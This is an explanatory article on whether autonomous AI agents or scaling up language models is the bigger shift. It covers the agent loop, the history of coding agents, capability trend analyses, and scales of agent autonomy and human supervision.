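# Would autonomous AI agents be a bigger shift than scaling up language models?

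## Language models, agents and the two views

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Since 2023, researchers, companies and commentators have disagreed about where the next large change in AI will come from. Some expect it from agents that can do long, open-ended work unsupervised, while others expect it from stronger language models and regard agents as one use of them.

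### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

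In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next word in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, told the newsletter Understanding AI that such models are "mostly autocomplete". A base model may continue a question with another question instead of answering it.

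Post-training turns the base model into something useful. It involves further imitation, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which of two responses human raters would prefer. For mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is correct or a program runs, which is cheaper and more reliable. A model can then make millions of attempts without a person looking at any of them.

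In *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They started with a pretrained model and taught it new problems either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. On problems that resembled the training examples, imitation usually brought faster progress. On unfamiliar problems, the models trained by imitation got worse as training went on, while those trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones. This matters for agents because long tasks regularly lead to situations that no training example covers.

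Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how they differ from other models with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and chose coffee beans.

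OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published an account of how it had trained the model on difficult mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. As training continued, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that models trained this way develop strategies "that look like 'reasoning' to humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

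This kind of training still depends on pretraining, because a model has to succeed at least occasionally for there to be any success to reinforce. The RLHF Book course lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites several sources suggesting that the method became workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards. Lee similarly argues that R1's habit of stopping to reconsider came partly from its pretraining data, which must have contained many examples of people doing so.

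### The agent loop

In an ordinary chat, a person types a request and the model produces an answer. An agent also needs software called a scaffold (many engineers call it a "harness"), which runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose an online shop has a function that should take ten per cent off a price. A test, a short program that checks another program, shows that the function returns 110 instead of 90. A programmer asks the agent to fix it.

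1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the programmer's request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder in which the agent is working. It sends all of this to the model.
2. The model responds with a request to run the test. The scaffold runs it and adds the error message to the prompt.
3. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests the file that contains the function. The file has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs.
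4. The model requests an edit to that line and then another run of the test. This time the test passes. Had it failed, the new error message would have gone into the prompt and the loop would have carried on.
5. The model produces an ordinary message saying that it has fixed the function. Because the message contains no request for a tool, the loop stops and control returns to the programmer.

The model chooses what to do at each step, and the scaffold does the rest. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, this includes executing commands, collecting their output and managing permissions. In Codex, the scaffold also has to carry the history of the task, because it sends the whole conversation again with every request. The prompt therefore grows with each step, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Bolin notes that an agent might make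 hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

How long an agent may run and what it may do without permission depend on its degree of autonomy, not on the loop itself.

### From AutoGPT to the coding agents

The loop is simple enough that hobbyists built popular versions of it within weeks of the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2023. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March. BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time; Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, listed it in April alongside more than half a dozen other projects. Both programs gave GPT-4 a goal, such as a meal plan for the week, asked it for a to-do list,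 and then prompted it to work through the list one item at a time.

The programs were small but attracted a great deal of attention. The investment firm Sequoia Capital reported that by 21 April more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred AutoGPT, more than had starred the programming language Go. Fortune (2023) wrote that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. Sequoia was more cautious, writing that autonomous agents might prove "a lasting paradigm shift" or merely one moment among many, depending on whom one asked.

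In practice the agents stalled. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible task list and sometimes finish a few of the items, but it would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and get further off track with each step. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never moved on to the second. Sequoia Capital saw agents repeat the same task in a loop, and noted that they learned little from their mistakes because users started a fresh agent each time. By the end of 2023 most people had stopped using the two programs. In Understanding AI, Lee concludes that the agents failed because GPT-4 was not capable enough.

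Better models revived the idea in 2024. Early that year, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a tool that would write a complete app from one prompt, but found the models' code too inaccurate. It tested a new generation of models in the middle of the year and decided it could now build the product, which became Bolt.new.

Expectations then far exceeded what the products could do. On 6 January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025). The same month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips such agents run on, told an audience at the CES trade show that "AI agents are the new digital workforce" (Fortune, 2025).

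A year later Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that none of this had happened. In one case, OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Karpathy thought the industry had overpredicted and preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that developers were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the underlying technology would never deliver on the promises.

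Newport allowed one exception, programming, where agents improved quickly. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that for most of that year he did not use Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. After Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the agent generally got his everyday problems right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models brought a similar improvement to Codex.

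In the same retrospective, from November 2026, Willison describes further steps. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 could solve most problems by brute force if he defined a goal and supplied the right tools. In the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing a strategy game he had found dull, and made it fun to play. He found that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, could build any software he could clearly describe. These are one experienced programmer's impressions, not measurements, but they cover the whole period and he recorded many of them at the time.

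### The two views, and a third

What may be called the agents-first view is that models can already solve hard problems in one go but can't yet finish long work reliably on their own. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues for a version of this view. It finds that models are far better at single steps than agents are at reliably completing long tasks, and calls this gap the "primary bottleneck" to lasting use of agents in the real world. It also reports that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. An older IBM Research article, *Large language models revolutionized AI. LLM agents are what’s next*, made a similar argument and quoted a Berkeley team's claim that leading results can come from "clever engineering, not just by scaling up training".

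The laboratories have set goals that fit this view. In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, states the company's aim of building "an automated AI researcher". In November 2026 DeepSeek presented a new architecture that it intends to make agents more autonomous, according to China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026). It is unclear from these goals whether a better kind of agent or simply a stronger model will achieve them.

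The models-first view holds that stronger models are the leap and that useful agents follow from them. Its supporters expect progress to come from scaling, which means spending more computation on training models and on letting them think. Willison's history of coding agents gives the clearest account of how stronger models led to useful agents. In September 2026, Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, described the models of November 2025 as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". Claude Code had existed for nine months by that November. In a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) had credited the change to a year of reinforcement learning on code with checkable results. Lee had reached the same conclusion in 2025 about the previous year's agents, under the heading "reinforcement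 learning made agents possible". Willison and Lee were explaining what had already happened, whereas supporters of the models-first view also expect the next leap to come about in the same way.

Other researchers describe the technology in ways that make it hard to separate better agents from better language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats the language model as a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that developers train through repeated decisions and their results. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes how planning, tool use and memory, which scaffolds used to supply, are "progressively being absorbed" into the model. If that is right, one training run produces both the stronger model and the better agent, and it makes little sense to ask which matters more. The essay *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin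 Fowler's website, also credits both the model and the software around it, calling Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness" a key moment for the use of AI.

Even Chen and colleagues, who place so much weight on the scaffold, do not claim to know how much of an agent's ability to carry out long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. They list this among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

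## What would make one shift bigger than another

People mean different things by a "bigger" shift, so even an exact account of what the model and the scaffold each contribute would not settle the dispute. Some are thinking of how engineers build AI, others of how fast its abilities grow, and others of how it changes work and society. A change can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

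### A shift in method

Sequoia Capital used the term "paradigm shift" in discussing agents. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used "paradigm" in two senses. The broad sense covers everything the researchers in a field share: theories, values, instruments and techniques. The narrow sense refers to a model piece of research, such as Newton's *Principia*, that suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them and sets the standard for a good solution.

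Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within their paradigm and ignore or explain away results that don't fit. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, the field loses confidence and enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. For Kuhn, a revolution revises existing beliefs and practices rather than merely speeding up progress, and the new paradigm may fail to explain some of what the old one did, which is known as "Kuhn-loss". The standards for judging theories also change. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought it a defect that his gravity acted at a distance without a mechanism. Once his theory had become the model, physicists counted its similarity to Coulomb's law of electrical attraction in favour of Coulomb's law.

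AI has been through changes of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the history of language processing into three paradigms, based on hand-written rules, statistics of word sequences, and neural networks. The change to neural networks involved a clear Kuhn-loss, since people could inspect a rule-based system to see why it gave an answer, whereas neural networks are largely opaque. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a change of standards over the same history. Classical statistical learning valued models simple enough to have mathematical guarantees. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, prevailed because of its results, although nobody fully understood why it worked so well.

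By Kuhn's criteria, agents so far are normal science. They run on the same kind of pretrained network as chatbots, and much of the knowledge that goes into training one goes into training the other. There was also no crisis. When AutoGPT stalled, developers waited for better models and tried again.

The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to technology in 1982. As quoted in *Cold numbers* (2019), he defined a technological paradigm as a model and pattern for solving selected problems, using selected scientific principles and materials. Ordinary progress within a paradigm follows a "technological trajectory". Semiconductors are a paradigm, and Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, describes their trajectory. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) adds that a paradigm includes unwritten know-how, shared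 ideas about how to improve things, and a basic design that engineers keep refining. Language models fit this description well, because their developers share much craft knowledge about training, a belief that more computation helps, and a basic design, the pretrained network.

In *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, Dosi and Yu (2018) call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however big or fast it is, and reserve "radical innovation" for a change of paradigm. An agent that could do a year's work alone might therefore still be a normal advance. But they add that a new paradigm usually changes which properties matter. Engineers who worked with valves worried about heat loss and vacuum, while those who worked with transistors cared less about heat loss and far more about miniaturisation. Agents have a better claim to being a radical innovation on this point, because someone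 who leaves an agent running overnight needs more than the good answer a chatbot's user wants. The agent must also notice its mistakes, keep track of what it has done and stop at the right moment. Dosi and Yu accept that revolutions are not always clear-cut and that normal advances sometimes mix with new sources of knowledge.

Whether agents would be a bigger shift depends largely on how broadly one defines the current paradigm. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) applies Dosi's concept to current AI and names the paradigm "Big Compute". That definition is broad enough to cover larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning and agents that work for hours, because all of them turn computation into ability. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a narrower definition and counts pretrained models such as GPT-3 as a new paradigm, because they turned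 AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), by contrast, describes language models as "natural extensions" of deep learning. Researchers disagree about whether language models themselves were a new paradigm, so the term is unlikely to settle the question for agents. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* notes that Dosi himself conceded that the similarities between science and technology may be tenuous.

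A shift in method is a change in the knowledge and basic design that developers build on. The shift is bigger when developers can keep less of their old knowledge, tools and standards. By this definition, a new scaffold around an existing model is a small shift, a new stage of training is a larger one, and replacing the pretrained network would be larger still.

### A shift in capability

A shift in capability is a break in trend, where an ability improves faster than its past trend would have predicted. Steady improvement does not count, however impressive. In the simplest case the trend is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is time in years and b is the gain per year. A break can raise a, b or both. Raising a alone produces a one-off jump that leaves the new line a fixed distance above the old one, while raising b produces a lasting increase in pace, so the gap grows every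 year.

Some quantities grow by doubling, and for these researchers fit the line to the logarithm. The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent succeeds half the time. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

- doubling every 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold growth in a year and 11-fold in two;
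- doubling every 3.6 months gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10-fold growth in a year and 100-fold in two.

These rates are close to those the evaluation group METR has measured for an earlier and a more recent period. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that even if the faster pace lasted only two years, horizons would remain about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That would put the technology roughly two years ahead of schedule.

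The result also depends on the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a demanding test in which a model must make progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because one that kept taking in new results would steepen as progress sped up, and possibly no model would ever pass. Detecting a speedup also takes time. In simulated data, the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) detected a doubling of pace about three months after it began, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average.

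*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for such breaks in four measures. Two were METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The others were an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index drawn from WeirdML V2, a test of the ability to write working code.

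To put tests of different difficulty on one scale, the researchers estimated an ability θ for each model. In the mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The points have no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not mean as much as one at the top.

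The researchers then fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a constant rate to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following months. For the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

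In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models started at about 137.3, while the line for other models stood at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The trend for reasoning models has been linear since. It implies a score of about 162 for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The index therefore shows no second break while coding agents were coming into everyday use.

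The date of the first break is less certain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed it in April 2024 for the capabilities index, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and in October 2024 for the time horizon. The index's pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The analysis required the trend lines before and after the break to meet, so a sudden jump would show up as an earlier bend. This may be why the April estimate falls before the first reasoning model.

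According to the April 2026 study, work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up concentrate on those two fields, which the laboratories had targeted and where software can check answers for reinforcement learning. WeirdML, where no speedup was detected, seems to support this caution. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone unnoticed. Agreement between the capabilities index and the time horizon is also weaker confirmation when both rely on similar tasks.

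The study also cannot show what caused the break, because reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning all spread within the same few months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth to the addition of reasoning to base models. New technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction, and on this account exponential progress will end without further breakthroughs. Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by June 2026, which could mean either that reasoning still had room to improve or that other breakthroughs had followed.

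Even measures of the same skill can show different trends. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on research taste, roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. One of its scores, the "compute multiplier", broke upwards from its earlier trend in December 2025 with GPT-5.2, even relative to the models' general capability. A second score, the "performance multiplier", seemed to bend on the same date, but a steady trend with ordinary noise would produce a bend that large 12 per cent of the time, so *TasteVal* kept a straight-line trend for that score.

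A model can stand out without marking a break in the trend. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Yet GPT-4 was only about three points above the trend line at its release, and Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it a year later, scored almost the same. The length of GPT-4's lead reflects its competitors' slow progress as much as its own advance.

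### A shift in effects

A shift in effects is a change in what people and organisations get done because AI is available. It can be measured in at least three ways: the amount of work AI completes without anyone stepping in, the output people and firms produce from a given amount of labour and money, and the pace of research. These measures may not rise together, since an agent might do a great deal of unsupervised work that nobody values, and a chatbot that only gives advice might raise output considerably.

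A technology's economic effects can trail its capabilities by years. Dosi and Yu describe technology as necessary but not sufficient for economic change, because the economy and its institutions have to fit it. They point out that China was plausibly ahead of Europe in technology for nearly a millennium, yet the industrial revolution did not happen there. Cimoli and Dosi make a similar argument about firms. A company could receive complete blueprints of a competitor's better technique and still do worse, because much of the relevant knowledge is in habits and routines, just as cooks can follow the same recipe with very different results. A company that buys an agent likewise has to work out which jobs to give it, how to check its work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

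According to a comment under *METR Time Horizons*, people need a higher success rate from AI where failure is expensive or success is hard to verify. Software does fairly well on both counts because programmers can test it and keep backups, whereas an error in moving a large ship may be impossible to undo. Automation may also depend on how much money it saves, what data and equipment are available, and attempts to protect jobs.

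Effects can also arrive suddenly while capability stays on trend. Willison found he could rely on Claude Code after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That model scored about 150 on Epoch's index, while Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored 153, and the trend line for leading models stood at about 154. The index alone would not have revealed the change, either because it doesn't measure something that matters for agents or because a modest improvement was enough to make a tool worth using.

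### Three past cases

GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models show how far the yardsticks can pull apart.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was new mainly in its method. Users could describe a task or give a few examples in the prompt instead of training a separate model. For this reason, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of a new paradigm to GPT-3. However, the network was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, and GPT-3 might count as a normal advance under Dosi and Yu's rule. There is little data on how much capability improved. Epoch's figures give a time horizon of about 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 9 seconds for the model listed under GPT-3's release date, but the margins of error overlap. Most of the public had never heard of GPT-3.

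ChatGPT, by contrast, added little to method or capability when it launched in November 2022. OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and Epoch's data date that model to January 2022 and GPT-3.5, the family of models ChatGPT ran on, to March. But ChatGPT offered a capable model in a free chat window, and the public took it up at once, two and a half years after GPT-3. It would still score poorly on unsupervised work, because a person normally read each answer and decided what to do with it.

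The reasoning models of late 2024 were a moderate change in method, because they added to pretraining instead of replacing it. They show the clearest gain in capability of the three cases. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes in December 2024, compared with 9 minutes for the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier. Many of the effects of reasoning models came later, through coding agents.

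| Case | Method | Capability | Early effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Largest | Uncertain | Smallest |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Smallest | Smallest | Largest |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Middle | Largest measured | Middle |

These rankings are partly a matter of judgment, and some could change. Someone who cares only about how developers train models might rank reasoning models first on method, and someone who counts unsupervised work would rank reasoning models above ChatGPT on effects. But no single case ranks first on every measure, so which shift was biggest depends on the measure used. The same is true when comparing agents with scaling. If agents took over a large share of office work while the models inside them stayed on the present trend, there would be a small shift in method, none in capability and an enormous one in effects.

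## What makes an agent autonomous

One way to measure a shift in AI's effects is by how much work AI completes without human intervention. That measure depends on what counts as autonomy, and researchers have no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, although many classifications include them.

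### Five meanings of the word

In its weakest sense, autonomy means acting with tools. An assistant that can run code or send messages is autonomous in this sense, even if it has to ask permission before each action.

A second meaning of "autonomous" is running for a long time, whatever the reason. An agent may run for hours because its task is hard, its model is slow, or it is stuck in a loop, as AutoGPT often was.

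Completing long tasks is different again, because it concerns difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon refers to a human expert's working time, not to how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete. Chen and colleagues measure a task's length by the number of decisions it requires in sequence, which they separate from the size of the model's context window and from whether the system keeps information between sessions. A scaffold that shortens the history, as Codex does, can let an agent work through a long task with a small window, and a system with a very large window may still keep nothing between sessions.

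Autonomy can also mean needing no human intervention. OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of multi-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But an agent may need no help because its job is easy.

In the most demanding sense, an autonomous agent chooses its own goals. A 1997 definition by the computer scientists Franklin and Graesser requires such an agent to pursue "its own agenda". Today's agents choose intermediate steps, but a person normally supplies the goal. The dispute over whether agents would be a bigger shift than scaling doesn't depend on this meaning, since an agent that could do a year of assigned work would change the economy even if it never chose its own goals.

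### Levels based on the user's role

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry uses numbered levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history and then adopts a newer scale for AI agents. That scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is based on what the user does.

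They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the request, which could be another AI agent. They illustrate the five levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and only the division of labour between user and agent changes.

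| User's role | What happens to the request | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user does the research, while the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The agent acts only on command |
| Collaborator | They share a plan; the agent reads reports and the user analyses data | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which literature to explore further | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
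| Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data, and asks only for passwords and for approval of the report's format | The user accepts or rejects what the agent proposes |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report and works around any obstacles | The user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Morris and colleagues propose another scheme, in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable.

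Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends partly on the available tools. An agent that has only a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the tools used, not on who approved it. A file deleted without a backup is gone even if a person approved the deletion.

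To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a required success rate and first runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short, the evaluator repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. If that rate were 80 per cent, an agent that succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice would belong at the consultant level.

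This test measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much user involvement its developers designed it to have. The same agent might pass as fully autonomous at a T of 50 per cent and need a collaborator at 95 per cent, so a level means little unless it is reported with the tasks and the success rate. A small difference in level can also overstate the difference in risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve", which is about as risky as one that needs no click.

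### Four dimensions instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents. Its scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from 0, for a system that acts only as a person dictates, to 5, for one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. A level 1 system can do a single automated task, and a level 3 system can do most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions.

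The second dimension, efficacy, is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. It combines the agent's power, from constrained to comprehensive, with the kind of environment: simulated, mediated by people, or physical. If both are numbered from 1 to 3, the published scores follow the rule

efficacy = power + environment − 1,

except that an agent that can only observe always scores 0. An agent with constrained power therefore scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world. The rule treats one step up in power as equal to one step up in environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores only as initial guidance.

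Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing and ordering many subgoals, to generating new goals independently. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle. The researchers rated AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
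|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet receive the same score for autonomy, although AlphaGo can only play Go, so it is useful to look at the other dimensions too. The environment categories fit software agents less well. An agent that deletes a company's records over the internet needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, so it fits neither the mediated nor the physical category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly through people, with some ability to affect the world more directly.

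The two schemes use different scales but agree on two points. Neither requires an agent to choose its own goals to count as fully autonomous. The agent at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale still works on a user's request, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put goals on a separate scale. Neither scheme recommends full autonomy as a general aim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its capabilities limited and its behaviour robustly aligned with people's intentions. Feng and colleagues see a case for it in closed environments, or where a user's involvement would make the result worse.

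Researchers differ on where an agent's autonomy comes from, which bears on the dispute between the agents-first and models-first views. Feng and colleagues hold that a developer can raise an agent's autonomy right away by changing its design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise autonomy and goal complexity, because it allows a system to get past obstacles without guidance. Both views can be true, since a developer decides how much an agent may do alone, while the model largely determines whether it does that work well.

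### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use agents in real work. It used complete sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link the sampled calls into sessions. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the records and no person read them.

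The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the decline may be due to an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

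The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Smooth growth suggests that better models were not the only cause, but it doesn't show how much ability was going unused. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. New models, more practice and a better product could all have contributed.

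Experienced users supervised Claude Code differently from newer ones. At the time, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would need more correction.

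The agent stopped itself more often than people interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). These counts do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments or how many of its questions were unnecessary.

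Of the sampled tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, although a person may also review an agent's work later, outside the record. The researchers also could not reliably tell real actions from tests, so a financial trade in the data might never have taken place.

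Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model or several agents working in parallel can finish the same work in a shorter turn, while an agent that is stuck can produce a very long one. The data also come from one company, and Claude Code's users mostly write software, so the findings may not hold for other work.

The approval figures are now dated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. Many users were evidently clicking through the requests while still paying attention to the overall direction. From 14 August, an automated check replaced most of these requests by default on several subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A high rate of automatic approval is now weaker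 evidence of users' trust, because it partly reflects Anthropic's choice of default. The change also supports the argument of Feng and colleagues, since it gave agents more autonomy without requiring a new model.

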